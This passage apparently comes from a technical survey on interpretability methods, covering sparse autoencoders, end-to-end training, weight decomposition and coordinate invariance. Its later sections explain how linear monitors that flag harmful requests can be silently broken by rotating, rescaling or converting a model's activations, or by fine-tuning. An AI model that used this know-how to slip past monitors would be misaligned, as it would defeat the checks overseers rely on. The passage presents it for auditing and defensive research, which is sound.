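In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how well an SAE scores when the network has learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated each latent.

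In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. They did little better than chance in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. This suggests that the patterns come from the text and that random layers largely preserve them.

Latents in random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens at any depth, whereas those in trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. The description scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models. A good description is therefore poor evidence that a latent is a feature of the model, but these results do not show that SAEs on trained networks find only the structure of the text.

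### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues changed what the SAE has to preserve. Their ordinary SAEs minimize the usual loss,

‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' scores and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. An end-to-end SAE instead passes the reconstruction x̂ through the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed, and minimizes

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

where y and ŷ are the model's output probabilities with the original activation and with the reconstruction.

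Two reconstructions that differ only by an inert change give the same ŷ and the same KL term. The SAE therefore can't lower the KL term by reproducing a null-space direction, an equal shift of all the logits or, just before the final normalization, the length of the vector. Reparameterizing the model also leaves the KL term unchanged, provided the reconstruction changes to match.

A third version adds the average squared error at later layers to the training loss, to keep the computation close to its original path. This gives up some of the invariance. In a LayerNorm model, for example, the extra term penalizes an error in the stream's mean, even though that mean doesn't affect any sublayer's output.

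Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs whose outputs replace the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. All three worsen the model's predictions by about the same small amount.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer errors | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

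End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Doubling the ordinary SAE's training data did not noticeably close the gap.

An example from layer 10 shows where some of the savings come from. On a two-dimensional map of the latents, one region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the SAE with later-layer errors. These latents point away from the first principal component, which is nearly the direction of the massive activations at the first token. At all other positions, swapping in the component's value from another text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 components. The ordinary SAE reproduced this component accurately at every position, while the other SAE reproduced it well at the first position (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). The latent counts are rough because the region's boundary is a matter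 of judgement, but the swaps support the claim that the ordinary SAE used many latents on variation that barely affects the output.

### Matching the output by another route

An SAE can match the model's output without preserving its computation. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, the plain end-to-end SAE had much larger errors at every later layer than the ordinary one. Adding those errors to the training loss brought the activations in late layers almost as close to the originals as ordinary training did. The plain end-to-end SAE's latents also differed substantially between random seeds, whereas those of the other two types were fairly stable.

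After the first position, the end-to-end reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. The sparsity penalty favours small scores, and Braun and colleagues point out that LayerNorm can restore the scale before the next sublayer reads the vector. But the stream itself stays short, and by the rule for N(cx + u), shrinking it to 31% has the same effect as making every later update at that position about three times as large. Adding the later-layer term raised the average length only to 56%.

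### Latents that still respond to inert variation

The KL term limits what the decoder has to write much more than it limits what the encoder reads. In the toy network that divides by length, a latent with encoder and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs both (3, 4) and (6, 8) exactly. The KL term is zero in both cases, so it doesn't penalize the latent for scoring twice as high on the second.

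A latent can even read only a coordinate that has no effect on the output. Suppose the activation is (u, n), the output is u, and n equals u on every training input. A latent that reads n and writes to the first coordinate produces the right output on all of them. But changing the activation from (1, 1) to (1, 5) leaves the original output at 1 and raises the latent's score to 5. Training on outputs cannot rule this out unless the training inputs include some where u and n differ.

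Output-based training therefore removes the incentive to reconstruct variation that doesn't affect the model's output, while cosine scoring makes the encoder less sensitive to one kind of that variation.

### A short fine-tuning stage

Most of the benefit of end-to-end training may not require its full cost. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the ordinary way and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

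½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

He reset α for each batch to make the two terms equal in size, which avoids tuning their balance by hand. This matters because the ratio between them varied from about 50 to 1,000 across settings.

The fine-tuning reduced the loss added by the SAE by 20% to 50%. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents while taking about half as long, but it did worse with 20. It can save much more time when several SAEs share one set of stored activations, because full end-to-end training has to run the language model again for each SAE.

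A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement. This suggests that much of the ordinary SAE's effect on the output comes from a simple error rather than a wholly wrong set of latents. Tests of the latents themselves gave mixed results. For SAEs with ReLU scores, single latents predicted concepts better after fine-tuning, but removing latents became less effective at correcting a biased classifier. Karvonen's method also keeps the squared-error term in the loss, so it still rewards reconstructing inert variation.

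### Weighting errors by their effect

Another option is to keep a reconstruction loss but weight each error by how much it changes the output. For a small error δ = x̂ − x in a language model,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ,  where G = JᵀHJ

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final normalized activation with respect to x. H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. G is called the pullback Fisher metric. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) found that the formula predicted the effect of small changes well in 99 tests on 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

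The loss δᵀGδ gives no weight to any direction in which a small change has no effect. It also stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates A, because δ becomes Aδ and G becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹. Ordinary squared error stays the same only under rotations.

The toy network shows both the advantage and the limit of this approach. At (3, 4), its output is 2 and its gradient is (0.16, −0.12). Because the network has only one output, the weighted error is the squared inner product of the gradient and δ.

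| Reconstruction of (3, 4) | Squared error | Weighted error | True change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.6, 4.8) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (3.8, 3.4) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| (−3, −4) | 100 | 0 | −4 |

The first two reconstructions have the same squared error, but only the second changes the output. The third reverses the activation, and the weighted error does not detect this at all because it relies on the gradient at (3, 4). A KL loss computed by running the model would detect it.

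There is still little evidence about dictionaries trained with the full Fisher weighting. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that ordinary SAEs use Euclidean error instead of the Fisher metric, but leaves an alternative objective to future work. Picozzi reports that a related correction improved dictionary learning, but it adjusts the decoder's updates and does not weight the reconstruction error by G.

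Gradients can also help choose which latents are active. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) changed the TopK step to use gradients as well as scores. A feature with a small activation but a strong influence on the output is then more likely to be selected. At a given sparsity, the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour better, and the latents were on average more effective for steering. Unlike an ordinary SAE, the method needs gradients from the later layers to encode an activation.

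A loss can also have too much invariance. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs to preserve whatever a linear probe could predict from the activations. If the rows of X are n activations, a regularized linear probe turns any set of labels y into predictions K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the strength of the regularization. The new loss term compares K_X with the same matrix for the reconstructions. It is zero whenever X̂ is a rotated copy of X, because a new probe can rotate its weights to match. The model's later weights are fixed and cannot do this, so Deshpande keeps a squared-error term to hold the coordinates in place.

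In three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, the extra term reduced errors in the probes' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the reconstruction error, but it made each training step about 21% slower. The new SAEs preserved the model's behaviour less well on the two-name task, and in one Pythia model they did not improve probes limited to a few latents. The information a newly fitted probe can extract is therefore not a reliable substitute for the information the model uses.

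### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, with a loss of

‖MLP(x) − Dz − c‖² + sparsity penalty

where the scores z come from the MLP's input x, and D and c are the decoder's weights and bias. Two inputs that the MLP treats alike have the same target, so the transcoder gains nothing by preserving the difference. If x is the stream before normalization, this includes its length. However, the loss counts every error in the MLP's output equally, even an error that no later layer reads.

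In the squaring example, the transcoder receives x and has to produce x². The loss doesn't depend on the nine inert directions of the hidden layer. But no single ReLU latent can produce x², so the transcoder still needs several latents to approximate it, even though the rest of the model uses x² as one variable.

A crosscoder uses one set of scores to reconstruct activations at several layers. Its loss adds up the squared errors at those layers:

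Σₗ ‖xₗ − Dₗz − cₗ‖² + sparsity penalty

A crosscoder can use one latent instead of many to represent a feature that persists through the network. But each term in its loss is an ordinary reconstruction error, so the loss adds no invariance to variation that doesn't affect later computation. The skip path can carry the same unread component through many layers, and reconstructing it at each layer reduces the loss.

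### Circuits that read in different bases

All of these methods assign one dictionary to a set of activations, but different circuits may read the same activation in different ways. Suppose size is the direction (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1) and "bear" is (0.8, 0.6). One circuit recalls facts about bears by reading the "bear" direction, while others read size or furriness. The activation for a bear can be described as either one unit of "bear" or 0.8 units of size plus 0.6 units of furriness. Adding both descriptions gives (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the actual activation.

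A dictionary could halve all three scores, but a circuit that reads "bear" would then appear to get half its input from the bear latent and half from the size and furriness latents. If the dictionary keeps only the bear latent or only the attribute latents, the circuits that read the other will look complicated. The problem grows with the number of concepts, such as when a model stores a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes.

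If a circuit reads the particular bundle of attributes that makes up a bear, the circuit is much simpler to explain when that bundle has a name, even if such a model has no separate concept of a bear. How often trained models work this way is an open question. If they do, a better loss on the activations will not solve the problem, and it makes more sense to decompose the weights and see which directions each piece reads.

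### Decomposing the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into components that sum to the original weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to select the most important components and trains them to reproduce the model's output without the others. It also penalizes complicated components. The method requires a lot of computation because each component is as large as the whole model, and it works only if the researcher chooses the number of active components well.

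Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with much smaller ones. They write each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

where subcomponent c reads along the vector V_c and writes along U_c. For each input, a small trained network gives the subcomponent an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number m_c between g_c and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights. The loss is

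weight error + β₁ · output error + β₂ · output error, one layer at a time + β₃ Σ|g_c|ᵖ

The last term pushes importances towards zero, which widens the range of the random numbers. A subcomponent can have low importance only if removing any part of it leaves the output almost unchanged.

This discourages subcomponents that read inert directions. Suppose a layer reads (u, n) with weights (1, 0). One could split the weights into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which both read n and cancel when added. Halving the first gives 0.75u − 0.5n, so both have to count as important to preserve the output. The single subcomponent (1, 0) produces the same output with half the penalty. If someone rotates the residual stream, rotating the subcomponents with it leaves the output unchanged for every choice of m_c.

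Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers and GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, apart from its embeddings. Their version, called VPD, also searches for the multipliers m_c that do the most damage. Its loss has five terms:

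β₁ · output error (worst case) + β₂ · output error (random) + β₃ · importance + β₄ · frequency + β₅ · weight error

The frequency term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs and are therefore important on many inputs.

The worst-case search guards against decompositions that match the model's outputs without showing how the model works. If unimportant components didn't have to be removable in any combination, one could invent a separate component for every training text, mark only that component as important for its text, and reproduce every output. VPD rules out such a lookup table because partly switching on the components for other texts would disturb the output.

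About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows the model's loss after different changes to the subcomponents.

| Subcomponents | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 |
| All kept in full | 2.72 |
| Multiplied by random numbers between importance and 1 | 2.84 |
| Multiplied by their importance | 2.99 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute, and 2.99 after about 9%, so the decomposition still misses much of what the model learned. Longer searches also find more damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is not desirable, because an extreme search can exploit tiny effects in circuits that are practically inactive. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

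At a given sparsity, VPD preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary transcoders that replaced all four MLPs. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's output, but those transcoders did badly on objectives they weren't trained on. Their latents were also less coherent than VPD's subcomponents in a test where a language model had to find the one text that did not activate the latent. Like the end-to-end SAEs, these transcoders seem to have matched the output more accurately partly by departing from the original computation.

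VPD's dictionary size is also more stable than that of transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders used almost all their latents, and larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones.

The decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. It processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model and 26 times the number used for each transcoder. Every step also required several passes through the model to search for damaging combinations.

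## How much invariance to require

A transformer's architecture permits the coordinate changes discussed so far, such as rotating the residual stream or reordering MLP neurons. A stronger principle would require interpretability methods to give matching results in every coordinate system.

### Full coordinate freedom

In the post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth works out what follows from that principle. Suppose a layer computes a function f. One can describe its input and output in new coordinates by choosing any reversible maps φ and ψ, and the layer then computes

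ψ(f(φ⁻¹(x)))

The maps may be nonlinear, so even a change to polar coordinates is allowed. The network's behaviour stays the same, because each layer undoes the previous layer's change. A coordinate-free method would find the same structures, suitably transformed, whichever maps the researcher chose.

Requiring invariance under every smooth, invertible change of coordinates removes every arbitrary choice of coordinates, but it also removes most of the structure. Near a given input, a smooth layer acts like its matrix of derivatives J, and new coordinates turn J into BJA⁻¹, where A and B can be any invertible matrices. Suppose J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the outputs are y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = 2y₁. If we use x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ as input coordinates, and y₁ and y₂ − 2y₁ as output coordinates, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 0). Suitable coordinates bring every other 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1 to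 the same form, so the only property of J that remains is its rank.

The new matrix is also sparse, and the same method makes any layer sparse. If all coordinates are equally acceptable, we therefore learn nothing about the network from finding sparse connections. Changing coordinates also preserves topology over the whole input space, such as whether the inputs that give a particular output form a line or a circle. Wentworth guesses that low-rank structure would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and that topology would add a little.

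Sutter, Minder and colleagues found a similar problem with causal claims in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They generalized DAS, which searches for a direction to patch, by allowing any invertible map from activations to new coordinates. They then patched one of those coordinates and mapped the result back. Under fairly weak assumptions, they proved that for any network and any algorithm, some such map aligns the two. In language models with random weights, their maps made every patch in the two-name task change the output as the algorithm predicted.

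The claim that a network implements an algorithm "in some coordinates" is therefore invariant under every change of coordinates, but uninformative. The complexity of the map is informative, since models needed simpler maps as training progressed, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Wentworth also concludes that the choice of coordinates should be restricted in some way. He prefers to exclude coordinate systems that would change completely after a small change to the weights. A commenter on the post suggests allowing only coordinate changes that still leave a neural network, which are the reparameterizations described in earlier sections. This restriction restores much of the lost structure. Sparse activity among MLP neurons becomes meaningful again because ReLU rules out rotations, but sparsity in the coordinates of a residual stream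 with folded gains remains arbitrary.

Karasan adopts this narrower class, and under the criterion a coordinate-dependent statistic can still describe one version of the model. This seems the right strength for a general rule, since it requires a method to ignore only differences that the architecture makes arbitrary.

### Definitions of interpretability by symmetry

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use symmetry for a different purpose in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They call a model interpretable for a particular user if it meets four conditions.

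| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the model's outputs |
| Information invariance | The model keeps the information its task needs and discards the rest |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts apply to the same objects as the user's |
| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class of functions the user can reason about |

For example, a model might predict 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This model would be interpretable to a researcher who can reason with piecewise-linear functions, but not to a student who can reason only with linear ones.

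These conditions apply to models, whereas the invariances in earlier sections apply to methods for studying models. For example, an SAE latent might fire on long activation vectors even though the model does not need their length. The model would then violate the second condition, and a researcher who concluded that the model uses whatever the latent detects would violate the requirement to respect inert variation.

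Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that such definitions don't make clear how a violation causes an existing method to fail. *The Standard Interpretable Model* partly answers this by turning each symmetry into a measurable constraint. For example, a model violates the constraint if enlarging an apple in a picture raises a person's judgement of its size but lowers the model's score for "size". This shows how the model fails, but doesn't explain how a probe or an attribution method would.

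Failures involving the invariances built into transformers are easier to trace, and they vary greatly in size. Rotation changed many verdicts in Karasan's pipeline, while removing length barely affected Aparin and Gaintseva's probes. An invariance argument can therefore identify a possible source of error, but measuring the error requires an experiment.

### Whether strict symmetry hides structure

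Joshi and colleagues also warn that a preference for certain symmetries could hide structure. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, provide the best evidence that strict symmetry can instead reveal structure. They trained small transformers to classify a point using labelled examples in the prompt. Reordering the features does not change the correct answer, and renaming the classes changes only its name, but ordinary training does not build these symmetries into each layer.

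Lutz and colleagues enforced them by shuffling the features and class labels before each layer's attention and restoring the original order afterwards. They drew a new shuffle on every forward pass, since the weights could have absorbed a fixed one. The resulting weights were regular enough to read off a formula for each layer:

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)
X ← X + α′AX
Y ← Y + γ′AY

X holds the examples' features, Y holds their labels, and the Greek letters are learned numbers. Each layer adds to every example a weighted average of all the examples, giving more weight to those with similar features and labels.

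The constrained models behaved almost exactly like ordinary ones. When Lutz and colleagues averaged predictions over five training runs, the two kinds of model's probabilities for the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98 on 10,000 tasks. Both kinds also responded similarly to small changes in the prompt. This is strong evidence that they learned nearly the same function, but weaker evidence that the ordinary models carry out the same steps in scrambled coordinates. If an ordinary model relied on an asymmetric shortcut, the constrained model would not contain it. These transformers had no MLPs or normalization layers and only one attention head per layer, so the method may be harder to apply to a language model.

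### Evidence about training

Strict invariance can also discard evidence about how a model was trained. Kurtosis, the measure of outlier coordinates, depends on the axes. Without that dependence, it could not have distinguished Caples and Neuhaus's Adam-trained model from the one trained with gradient descent. Kurtosis could help infer which optimizer produced a set of weights if nobody has rotated them since training.

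Wentworth suggests that if training introduces preferred coordinates, researchers should study the whole training process in a coordinate-free way. For Adam, this means applying the same relabelling to the initial weights, every checkpoint and the optimizer's running averages. Adam respects signed permutations, so in an RMSNorm model the finding that outliers appeared should still hold after any such relabelling, while a finding about coordinate 138 should then refer to whichever coordinate now holds its values.

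Comparing two runs also requires knowing which coordinates correspond. Sweeney tested ways of matching them on fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B where the correspondences were known. Matching only the final checkpoints recovered 60.3% of the coordinates, while chaining matches between successive checkpoints recovered 91.1%. McCann proposes that the residual stream also rotates between checkpoints of a single run. If so, a researcher who follows a fixed direction through training could mistake a change of coordinates for a change in what the model has learned.

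### Monitors that use ignored information

A monitor is a probe that runs alongside a deployed model and raises an alarm, for example when a user makes a harmful request. It needs to identify such requests correctly, whether or not the model uses the same information. But a claim that the model refuses because it recognizes the request as harmful requires evidence that the model uses that information.

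Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that some tasks require more precision than others. Linear classification is still possible after the activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix and shifted, because classes that a linear boundary separates remain separable. Steering requires finding the subspace that belongs to a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding individual elements.

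A monitor must still change when the model's coordinates change. The probe from an earlier section that uses the activation's length to detect questions has weights (1, 1) and b = −10, and it raises the alarm when its score is positive. The table shows its score for a question whose activation is originally (8, 6), using the same rotation as before.

| Version of the model | Activation | Monitor's weights | Score |
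|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (8, 6) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Rotated | (9.6, −2.8) | (1, 1) | −3.2 |
| Rotated | (9.6, −2.8) | (1.4, −0.2) | 4 |
| Whole stream halved | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | −3 |
| Whole stream halved | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | 4 |

All three versions can compute the same function, but the original monitor misses the question in two of them. Rotating or rescaling the monitor's weights to match restores its score exactly. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use symmetries like these to determine which families of probes are suitable. Linear probes are suitable under rotation because every linear probe on the original activations has an equivalent on the rotated ones. Probes limited to ten coordinates are not, because a rotation can spread the information in those ten across the whole vector.

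Some conversions delete the information a monitor relies on. For example, converting a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm sets the mean of the residual stream to zero for every input. A monitor that relied on the mean would stop working, and no new weights could recover the mean from the converted stream. The conversion preserves the model's outputs, so testing them would not reveal the loss, but deleting information the model uses would change its outputs on some inputs. A monitor that relies on information the model doesn't use therefore needs its own test after every conversion.

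Fine-tuning can also change inert information. In a LayerNorm model, adding the same number to every entry of a sublayer's output bias has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for that bias has a mean of zero. Gradient descent without weight decay therefore leaves the mean of the bias unchanged, but Adam can change it. If the gradient is (3, −1, −2), Adam's first step depends only on the signs (1, −1, −1), which have a mean of −1/3, so the step shifts the monitored mean.

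### Monitors after fine-tuning

Real monitors have transferred fairly well between related models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. On the original prompts, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°.

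A probe's score responds only to movement along its weights, so part of this rotation may not have affected it. If the classes were spherical clusters with equal spread and only the angle mattered, a 30° rotation would leave 87% of their separation. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models, where the rotation was 30° to 35°.

AUROC can stay stable while the false alarm rate changes. At their default threshold, the probes flagged harmless prompts that sounded dangerous 29% to 42% of the time in the base models and 38% to 68% of the time in the distilled ones. Anyone who reuses a monitor after fine-tuning should therefore recalibrate its threshold. Tsatsos did not test whether the models use the information the probes detect, so his results do not show whether unused information is especially fragile.

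In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families. They fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's on 600 unlabelled sentences and applied it to the probe. For labels that depend on the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. More flexible maps matched the activations more closely but produced worse probes.

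Transfer was worse when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. For probes that predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62, or from 0.78 to 0.71 for probes that used the difference between class averages. Part of the reason is that the same prompt can sway one model and not another. In preliminary experiments, Alpman and Altun also tried to write rotated activations or weights into the second model, but this failed the criteria they had set in advance. Successful monitoring is therefore weak evidence that two models share a mechanism.

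### Matching claims to invariances

The invariances a result needs depend on what the researcher claims it describes.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Changes that should not affect it | What it may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function | Which input words affect the answer most | Inert variation and any rewriting that preserves the outputs | Inputs and outputs |
| This set of weights | Which direction an attention head reads | Inert variation, and reparameterization after mapping directions and indices back | How the network divides up the computation |
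| A training run | Adam produced outlier coordinates | Relabellings that the architecture and optimizer respect, applied to the whole run | The axes the optimizer used |
| The data | This prompt is a harmful request | Reparameterization, after converting the probe to match | Information the model ignores |

The first row is the strictest because two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. A bare statement that coordinate 138 is the largest in a particular checkpoint needs no invariance, but it explains nothing about the computation. Researchers should state which kind of claim they are making. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could read about half of them as asserting more than the evidence supported.

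The following audit tests whether a result has the invariances its claim requires.

1. Choose several transformations from the relevant row. A rotation of the residual stream will not test everything. For example, doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights preserves the function, but it halves the gradient for the query weights and doubles it for the key weights. A comparison of gradient sizes would therefore change by a factor of four.
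2. Confirm that the outputs stay the same. Karasan required identical chosen tokens and errors below 0.0001 in their log-probabilities. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) counted how often rescaling changed a language model's top-ranked next token. The median rate was zero, and the only exception, at 0.0492%, came from rounding.
3. Rerun the whole method, including any preprocessing, with the same thresholds. If it involves randomness, also rerun it on the original model with a new seed to measure its ordinary variation.
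4. Map directions and indices back to the original coordinates, then compare both the scores and the decisions that follow from them.
5. Run the method on a model that should give a different result, such as a copy with random weights. A method that always gave the same answer would pass the first four steps.
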